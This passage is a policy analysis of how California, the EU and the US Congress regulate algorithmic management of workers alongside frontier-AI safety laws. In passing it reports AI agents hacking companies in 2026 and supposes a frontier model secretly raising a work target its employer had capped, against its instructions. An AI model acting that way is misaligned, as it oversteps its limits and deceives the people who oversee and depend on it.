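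Labour researchers still welcomed the result. Annette Bernhardt told Merchant that it was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" after years with "literally no rules of the road", but added that much remained to be done. California already had some rules, including AB 701 and the privacy agency's regulations, but none required a human to check a dismissal. Veena Dubal, a labour law scholar, called the result "not the best, but pretty good". Gonzalez, whose federation sponsored SB 947, said it "should be a stronger bill".

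### Whether SB 53 delayed the worker laws

The veto delayed protections for workers by about 18 months. SB 7 would probably have applied from January 2026, since most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them, and SB 947 starts in July 2027.

The No Robo Bosses Act (SB 7) got its hearings and passed both chambers in the same session as SB 53, the frontier-model bill, so competition for legislators' time does not explain the delay. SB 53 may have displaced other worker bills, but SB 7 is the one critics cite, and the governor vetoed it.

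No public evidence shows that SB 53 affected the veto, and the reasons Newsom gave concerned notices, breadth and overlap. But signing a prominent AI safety law may also have made it easier for him to veto a bill that employers disliked, by protecting him from the charge that he was soft on technology companies. His office does present these laws together, and Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the worker protections as part of the state's "AI safety framework".

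The events of 2026 count against this explanation. Fear of AI catastrophe was much stronger in September 2026 than a year earlier, after AI agents had hacked several companies. Newsom signed two bills on monitoring AI models that month. If concern about catastrophe gave him cover to reject worker bills, he had more cover in 2026 than in 2025, yet he signed SB 947.

Lobbying explains more. Part of the technology industry could accept SB 53, which dealt with publishing safety plans, while its trade group NetChoice fought SB 7, which dealt with dismissals. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, NetChoice asked him to veto SB 7 and four other bills (Daily Journal, *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills*, 2025). In NetChoice's letter, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) reminded him that money from technology companies had helped the state close a budget deficit.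 Meta, meanwhile, called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation (Fortune, 2025).

Business groups opposed the bill just as visibly in 2026, when Newsom signed it, so their opposition cannot fully explain the veto. By then the bill was narrower and the unions had more leverage. In February 2026, union leaders warned Newsom that his decisions on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. Gonzalez also thought public opinion on AI had shifted since the veto. These changes fit the timing better than anything about frontier models.

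The sequence of events supports the complaint that employers' objections delayed and then weakened a modest protection, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 delayed the worker laws. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor's administration will have to decide how actively to enforce the $500 penalty.

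## The European Union: the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, covers both frontier models and workplace software. California handled the two in separate bills, and critics there can only guess whether SB 53 affected the fate of SB 7. The EU institutions settled both sets of duties together, and two years later they chose one set to postpone.

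The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It places most of its duties on the developers of AI systems and fewer on deployers such as employers. The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, and it goes further than the Act in addressing the pressure that software puts on them.

### What the AI Act requires at work

The AI Act bans the sale or use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, which means legislators added it during the negotiations. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

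*EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes some fine distinctions in the Commission's guidelines. Software may be used to detect that a job applicant is smiling, but not to infer that the applicant is happy. The ban covers emotions inferred from keystrokes or posture but not from written text, so it doesn't stop an employer from scanning staff emails for anger. The guidelines also seem to allow emotion recognition in staff training if the personnel department never sees the results, an exception that isn't in the Act.

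Other workplace uses are legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. Point 4 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended to recruit people, to decide their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. This is close to a definition of algorithmic management. A vendor can sometimes avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its tool does only a narrow task, but not if the tool profiles people, which includes evaluating their performance at work.

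Developers of these systems must assess risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. They check their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Employers must follow the developer's instructions, give a competent person the authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Before using a high-risk system, employers must also tell the affected workers and their representatives. The Act doesn't require them to negotiate, but *Recital 92* of its preamble leaves existing duties to consult workers in place. A worker dismissed on the basis of such a system's output can ask the employer to explain what part the system played.

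These rules would not help the hypothetical picker, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out simple programs like the scan counter.

If an employer adopts a system that learns from past shifts and sets each picker's target, the system is high-risk under the AI Act. Its developer has to assess risks to health and safety, but only those the developer can reduce through design or technical information. The developer could build in a maximum pace, or instruct employers not to exceed one, and the employer would have to follow that instruction. But the Act sets no maximum, and a developer that puts a strict limit in its manual may lose customers to one that doesn't.

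*Recital 57* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the high-risk label by the effects on careers, livelihoods and workers' rights, including discrimination and privacy. It does not mention injuries, so legislators seem to have had other harms in mind.

### Duties for the most capable models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models trained with less computation.

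Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models.

Systemic risk is much broader than catastrophic risk in SB 53, because it doesn't require a minimum number of victims or that the harm come from a single incident. Effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights can qualify if they come from the model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. If one model set the pace of work in thousands of European warehouses and injuries rose, the AI Office could at least ask the model's developer about the injuries. The developer would probably be right to reply that setting a pace takes no advanced capability, since a scan counter can do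 it.

In practice, the duties mainly concern catastrophic risks. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

### The Digital Omnibus

The employment duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months.

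| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for employment systems, including notice to workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
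| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before employers would have had to start telling workers about high-risk systems.

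The right to an explanation kept its original start date, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start in December 2027. Workers probably can't use this right before then.

The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, a reason the European Union repeated in the regulation's preamble. Several countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Together these problems had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

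Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties on employment systems would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. The final law keeps only the December 2027 date. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* presents the fixed date as a gain in certainty, which it is for companies, but workers lost the chance of an earlier start.

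The delay also exempts more systems entirely. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells one unit before that date can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the requirements. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer who buys such a system in 2029 would apparently not have to tell anyone about it under the AI Act. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

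Many AI products change often, and a vendor that replaces the underlying model may lose the exemption. But a vendor of a stable monitoring tool now has 16 more months to put it on the market, and the exemption gives the vendor a reason not to improve the tool afterwards.

The rules are stricter for developers of general-purpose models, who must bring models released before August 2025 into compliance by August 2027 even if they don't change them.

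### Whether the delay bears out the critics

The critics are right that the duties on the most capable models took effect first. The employment duties will follow 28 months later, rather than 12 as originally planned.

Legislators planned those first 12 months. The AI Act's preamble says the duties for general-purpose AI models should start early because the technology was advancing and spreading quickly, so legislators did regard it as more urgent than workplace systems.

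The other 16 months have a more ordinary explanation, which is that it is easier to start supervising a few large developers than every employer who buys a scheduling tool. The rules for high-risk systems needed technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries. The duties for model developers needed one office in Brussels and a code of practice for a small number of companies, and the code was ready in July 2025.

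Fear of catastrophe is a poor explanation for the delay. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in credit scoring, policing and education, so legislators weren't singling out workers. They also added a ban on non-consensual sexual images and set it to apply within five months, so they could act quickly on a present harm. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools took effect six months before the duties on frontier models.

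The Act's history also counts against the claim that attention to catastrophic risk displaces protection for workers. The 2021 proposal already listed AI used in employment as high-risk and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules after ChatGPT appeared, and in the same negotiations they strengthened worker protections by adding the ban on emotion recognition at work.

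Still, the official reasons do not justify the whole delay. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell staff that software is evaluating them, so legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for that duty and postponed the rest. The best defence of delaying this duty too is that employers must know which systems are high-risk, and the guidance on that was still a draft when Paul, Weiss described the agreed delay. But an employer unsure whether a system is high-risk could tell the workers anyway.

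Unions had objected to relying on the AI Act well before the delay. The European Trade Union Confederation called in December 2022 for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. In November 2026, Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, told Demokraatti (*Pomoni on algoritmi*, 2026) that she feared the political climate would water down Europe's next reforms. The article reports the union view that digital monitoring is already routine and the law lags behind it. This objection is to deregulation and would apply even if the AI Act had never mentioned frontier models.

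### Algorithmic management in the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), regulates how the companies behind those apps use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them, whether or not the software counts as AI.

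The Platform Work Directive's chapter on algorithmic management starts by limiting what platforms may do with personal data in algorithmic management systems. They may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations, including those with union representatives. They may not collect data while the person is off duty. They also may not predict whether someone will join a union or strike, infer traits such as ethnicity, health or migration status, or identify people by matching their faces or fingerprints against a database. These bans protect self-employed people as well as employees, from the moment they apply for work.

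Platforms must tell people which systems they use, the main factors in a decision and how much each one counts. At least every two years they must evaluate how automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who carry out these evaluations need the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

A human must make any decision to suspend or end someone's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The person can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. California's SB 947, by contrast, gives the employee no right of appeal.

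The deadlines are poorly coordinated because the platform has two weeks from the request to answer but must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it. A courier who complains five days after the decision could wait until day 19 for a reply, five days after the correction was due.

The Platform Work Directive's safety article, which matters most for injuries, requires platforms to evaluate the risks their systems pose, including accidents, mental strain and ergonomic problems, and to introduce protective measures. It also bars them from using the systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their health.

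A delivery app might give a courier 12 minutes to deliver a meal 4 kilometres away, and offer fewer jobs to anyone who is often late. The ride alone takes nearly ten minutes at 25 km/h, the speed at which the motor of an ordinary electric bicycle must cut out. That leaves a little over two minutes in total for red lights and stairs. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform would have to assess the risk of accidents and could not keep the deadline if it put undue pressure on couriers.

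The Platform Work Directive's ban on putting "undue pressure" on workers comes closer to regulating the pace of work than any rule in the AI Act. It also goes further than California's AB 701, which does not limit pace between breaks. However, the directive does not define "undue pressure", so courts will have to decide how much time a deadline must allow for delays such as red lights.

Another weakness of the safety article is that it protects only people with an employment relationship, while the rules on data and dismissal also protect the self-employed. A self-employed courier given the same 12 minutes would first have to show that the platform acts as an employer. The directive makes this easier by presuming employment where the facts show direction and control, and the platform then has to prove otherwise.

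Enforcement is also less certain. For breaches of the rules on data, transparency and human review, the directive uses the maximum fine in EU data protection law, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Each country sets its own penalty for putting undue pressure on workers, and the directive requires only that the penalty be effective, dissuasive and proportionate.

### Four countries out of 27

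A directive normally gives workers no claim against a private company until their own country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing this with the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026. According to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

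Germany was among the countries that missed the deadline. A month before it, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) wrote in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called on the government to present a draft bill. Simet and Bacciarelli reported that France was also still drafting. According to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, unions warned that other countries planned to weaken existing labour laws.

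The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that on the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to court, and they risk fines, but such cases often take years.

The missed deadline counts against the distraction argument, because concern about catastrophe can't be what held up a debate over whether Uber drivers are employees. The directive has nothing to do with frontier models, and 23 of 27 governments failed to write it into law in the two years they had.

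### A law for everyone else

The Platform Work Directive does not protect a warehouse picker with an ordinary contract, even if the warehouse's software closely resembles a courier's app. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that the directive, the AI Act and data protection law together do not cover some algorithmic management tools used in conventional jobs. They add that a system can meet every privacy rule and still impose unreasonable targets.

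*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament called for new rules on algorithmic management at work in November 2025. Parliament wanted to extend protection beyond platform workers to workers in general. It can't introduce EU laws, so it has to ask the Commission for a proposal. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, adopted its own roadmap for AI at work in March 2026 (EESC, 2026).

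The Commission plans to respond with a Quality Jobs Act that includes a chapter on algorithmic management. It opened the second phase of its consultation in July 2026, and the proposal is due on 15 December.

Drafts have already leaked, though the Commission can still change them. According to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026), one would ban dismissal by algorithm and the tracking of emotions, let unions request reviews of flawed systems, and provide compensation for harm. Stanciuc reports a proposed ban on using AI to process workers' brain data, though national governments could allow it for purposes such as detecting fatigue in dangerous jobs. Member states, in consultation with unions and employers, would also have to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate.

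A ban on brain monitoring would be easy to support, partly because few employers do it. Warehouse pickers would benefit far more if the Commission extended the Platform Work Directive's ban on undue pressure to employers other than platforms.

Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to bargain with workers over the design and introduction of these systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. The AI Act's notice duty has this weakness. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to establish a general rule, but the result weakens the objection that consultation has to be expensive.

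Even a strong proposal for the Quality Jobs Act will take time to reach workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At that speed, the Quality Jobs Act would reach workers at the end of 2031.

### Whether combining the two kinds of law protects workers

The AI Act covers workplace software, but much of the neglect now comes from its timetables, exemptions and enforcement. Although a system that sets a picker's target is on the high-risk list, its developer and the employer have no high-risk duties until December 2027, and perhaps none after that if the system is already on sale by then.

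Enforcement will be uneven too. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, and the Omnibus gave it new powers over some systems built on those models and called on the Commission to give it enough staff. National authorities will supervise most employers, and the delay happened partly because these authorities were set up late. For example, the AI Office would generally supervise a company that trained its own general-purpose model and built its own warehouse software on it, while a national authority would usually supervise a company that bought similar software from a vendor.

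But workers would not necessarily have done better with a separate law. The Platform Work Directive, which is separate, has stronger rules on dismissal and pressure, yet most couriers still can't rely on it. The combined Act had the advantage of being a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so its ban on emotion recognition at work took effect across the EU on the same day without national legislation.

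The EU regulated the pace of work before either law. A 1989 directive on safety and health requires employers to adapt work to the individual, in particular to alleviate monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". Every member state has written it into national law, and it covers warehouses whether a foreman, a scan counter or a frontier model sets the rate. Inspectors could use it now rather than waiting until December 2027, but because its wording is general, they would face some of the same problems of proof that defeated Washington State in its case against Amazon.

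## The US Congress and federal limits on state AI laws

US federal law has no equivalent of the EU's 1989 rule on monotonous, machine-paced work, and no statute written for algorithmic management. Three bills before Congress would start to fill this gap, much as the 2024 Senate report on Amazon recommended. Meanwhile, the White House and other members of Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. If they succeed, workers could lose some of the protection they already have.

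### The Warehouse Worker Protection Act

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced the current Warehouse Worker Protection Act in July 2025, and a House version followed five days later. The bill would apply to employers with more than 200 workers in warehousing, wholesale, online retail and express delivery.

The bill repeats the main rules of California's AB 701 on written quotas, breaks and toilet time, and adds stricter ones. Employers could not set output targets for periods shorter than a day, which would rule out hourly rates and takt times. They could not count breaks against workers, or punish them based on a running tally of idle minutes or solely for ranking below colleagues. Workers would get a paid 15-minute break for every four hours of work.

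These rules would probably protect the hypothetical picker, who handled 780 items in an eight-hour shift against a quota of 100 an hour. The employer would have to replace the hourly quota with a daily one, say 800 items. If the toilet break took 18 minutes, as before, the employer would have to exclude that time, which would lower the target to 770 items for the remaining 7.7 hours. The picker would meet that target even without credit for helping a colleague with a heavy box.

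Senator Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Markey Reintroduce Warehouse Worker Protection Act* that the bill would prohibit speed quotas. That overstates the bill's effect, because it would still allow daily targets, which are speed quotas, and it sets no maximum. If workers could still take their breaks and follow safety rules, an employer could demand 3,000 picks in a ten-hour shift, far above the 1,940 that Amazon's Elderwand team proposed. Like AB 701, the bill may also fail to cover Amazon's weekly rankings, because it counts only targets measured over a day or less as quotas.

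A separate part of the bill deals with injuries more directly by ordering OSHA to issue an ergonomics standard for these workplaces within four years. It lists slower work and job rotation among the possible remedies. In 2001, Congress barred OSHA from reissuing its old ergonomics standard without a new law, which this bill would provide. If the bill became law in January 2027, OSHA would still have until January 2031 to issue the standard.

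Enforcement would be much tougher than in California. The maximum penalty is $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeated or wilful ones. At the ordinary maximum, fines for the violations that cost Amazon $5.9 million in California would total about $4.5 billion. A regulator is unlikely to seek that much, but the threat would strengthen its position in settlement talks. The Labor Department would have to inspect any sizeable employer whose injury rate reached 1.5 times the industry average, whereas California's commissioner can decide not to. Employers contesting a serious OSHA citation would also have to fix the hazard during the appeal unless they won a stay.

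### No Robot Bosses and Stop Spying Bosses

The other two bills regulate software in any industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) covers employers with at least 11 workers, including contractors and job applicants. Its definition of an automated decision system includes anything that uses computation to help make a decision, so it clearly covers the scan counter.

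An employer could not rely solely on such a system to decide hiring, firing, discipline, pay or scheduling. Before using a score at all, the employer would need to have the system tested, tell workers about it and have an experienced person corroborate the result. The worker would then get an explanation and a copy of the data within seven days, and could appeal to someone other than the first reviewer. SB 947 offers no such appeal. The federal bill also covers pay, so it would give a remedy to the delivery drivers who lost a bonus because of errors by their van cameras.

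The House bill also lets workers opt out of management by software and have a human manager instead. This could be expensive for an employer with thousands of pickers, and it might not help the pickers much, since a human manager could hold them to the same 100 items an hour. The tests the bill requires mostly check for discrimination and whether the system works, and none is specifically about injury.

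Markey and Senator Brian Schatz introduced a Senate version in June 2026 that would also make developers assess these systems every year (Senator Markey's office, *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*, 2026). On the same day, they and Senator Cory Booker introduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would limit the data employers collect to what is strictly necessary for legitimate purposes, ban monitoring of union activity and off-duty conduct, and let workers see and correct their records. A new division of the Labor Department would enforce it (Congressman Deluzio's office, *Deluzio, Bonamici Reintroduce Stop Spying Bosses Act to Protect Workers' Privacy*, 2026). A warehouse could easily argue that it needs to count scans, so this bill would do more to limit cameras in break rooms than to limit the pace of work.

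None of the three bills has advanced. As of September, the Senate's No Robot Bosses bill had not moved since its introduction, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026). The other five versions were also in committee in August or September. All six lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The quota bill has drawn the most Republican support in the Senate. LegiScan lists ten Democrats, two Republicans and an independent as its Senate sponsors, while no Republican senator had joined either of the software bills when Markey introduced them. The House version of No Robot Bosses has one Republican sponsor, James Moylan, Guam's non-voting delegate, according to LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025). Bipartisan support may be easier to win for a rule against punishing people for toilet breaks than for a rule on automated decision systems.

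### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a catastrophic-risk bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists "healthy labor and other markets" among the things advanced AI puts at risk, alongside national security, public safety and civil liberties. The bill seems intended to address both catastrophic risk and labor concerns.

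The duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. These developers would have to give code, training data and other material on request to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would test how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", and the department would recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days.

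The bill's definition of such an incident includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The bill does not define a healthy labour market. Read literally, the "and" means an incident has to erode all three at once, though officials might well read it more loosely.

The bill does not mention quotas, workplace monitoring or injuries. Severe and widespread monitoring might count as an erosion of civil liberties. An individual injury is hard to describe as a labour-market event, a phrase that better fits mass unemployment or falling wages. Even in those cases, the bill would produce test results and a report to Congress, but would not protect jobs or impose duties on employers.

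If a frontier model sets the picker's target at the employer's request, the bill offers the picker no protection. If the model secretly raises a target that the employer had capped, the bill classes this as a loss of control, even if no one is injured, because the model has acted contrary to its instructions. Like SB 53, the bill addresses whether the model follows its instructions, not how fast the picker has to work.

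Some senators evidently see no need to choose between addressing catastrophic AI risk and protecting workers. Hawley and Blumenthal were among the original sponsors of the warehouse bill two months before they introduced the risk bill, and Blumenthal later cosponsored the two bills on workplace software. Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, also backs all three worker bills.

In the Senate, the risk bill went to the Commerce Committee and the worker bills went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so they do not compete for the same hearings there either. The bills could still compete for floor time, but none has come close to reaching the floor.

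### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order to discourage such laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them, and called on officials to draft a federal law that would override those that conflict with the administration's policy.

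The order allowed exceptions in that draft for child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but named none for frontier models or employment. It also criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which covers hiring, so the order was clearly aimed at workplace rules too. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California passed SB 947 nine months later.

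The most detailed proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The draft would also bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

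By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The White House agreement of 29 September 2026 has no legal effect on state law. Trump signed it with the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its title as the "Joint Commitment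 on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes steps that concern the companies' own models. The agreement says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If Congress did so and also overrode state law, the agreement would matter much more to workers.

### Whether SB 947 and AB 701 would survive

The House draft is the better test case because its key wording is public. It would freeze state laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53 is an obvious candidate because a company falls under it by training such models. If the draft became law in early 2027, California could not enforce SB 53 until 2030.

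SB 947 would probably survive. It binds employers rather than developers, and nobody has to train a model differently to comply. Its ban on inferring workers' religion or ethnicity applies to how employers use software. A vendor could argue that the ban also restricts what it can build, but a court would have to read the word "targeting" very broadly for it to cover the ban.

A small change in the draft's wording could alter this. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) paraphrases the draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". Federal pension law overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, and courts have struck down many state laws under that phrase. Similar wording in the AI bill would help an employer challenging SB 947.

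The Senate draft is a greater threat to SB 947 if "state AI laws" includes laws on how employers use AI. SB 947 also covers statistics and data analysis, so a court might strike it down only for AI systems. An employer that used a simple scan counter would then need a human check before dismissing the picker, while one that used a frontier model would not.

AB 701 is safest. It regulates quotas and never mentions AI, so it would survive even a broad override of AI laws.

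| Federal measure | SB 53 | SB 947 | AB 701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Could face a federal lawsuit | Could face a federal lawsuit | Probably unaffected |
| House draft, June 2026 | Frozen for three years | Probably survives | Survives |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Probably overridden | At risk if the override covers uses of AI | Probably survives |
| White House agreement, September 2026 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

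The Warehouse Worker Protection Act would set a national minimum for limits on quotas, preserving any state limits that are comparable or stronger. The House draft, by contrast, would replace state rules on developers with federal ones. It does not address work, so pickers in states with no quota law would remain unprotected.

### Unions and AI safety groups

Both unions and AI safety advocates criticised the House draft within days. Tech Times lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents, and House Democrats rejected it hours after its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Opposing the same bill is less than a joint campaign, and the unions' support for SB 53 in 2025 is a clearer case of the two camps working for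 the same law.

The unions opposed the draft even though it would mainly have frozen laws like SB 53, and probably not the workplace laws that unions support. They may have feared that its wording could be read broadly, or that Congress would later extend the precedent to employment. Either fear gives unions a practical reason to defend state frontier laws.

Safety groups and unions have different interests in what Congress might offer in return. A safety group could reasonably give up SB 53 for a federal power to block dangerous models. Unions would gain little from that power at work, and they could lose SB 947 before it takes effect in July 2027. Safety groups have also put little visible effort into the worker bills. Markey's office lists eight organisations that endorse the two software bills. They are unions and civil liberties, privacy and labour groups, and none is devoted to catastrophic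 risk.

A deal of this kind is the most plausible way for the two causes to compete in Congress. Legislators would get a strong frontier law by giving industry a broad override of state laws, and workers in California would lose a protection they had just won, even if nobody had been distracted from workplace harms. That would be much better evidence for the critics than anything in SB 53, whose new duties left existing worker protections in place. The House draft avoids this trade because its freeze covers only the development of models. The Senate negotiators could avoid it too, by stating in their bill that states may still regulate how employers use software. Safety groups could support such a clause without hurting their own cause, because it would not weaken the duty of care or the power to block a model.
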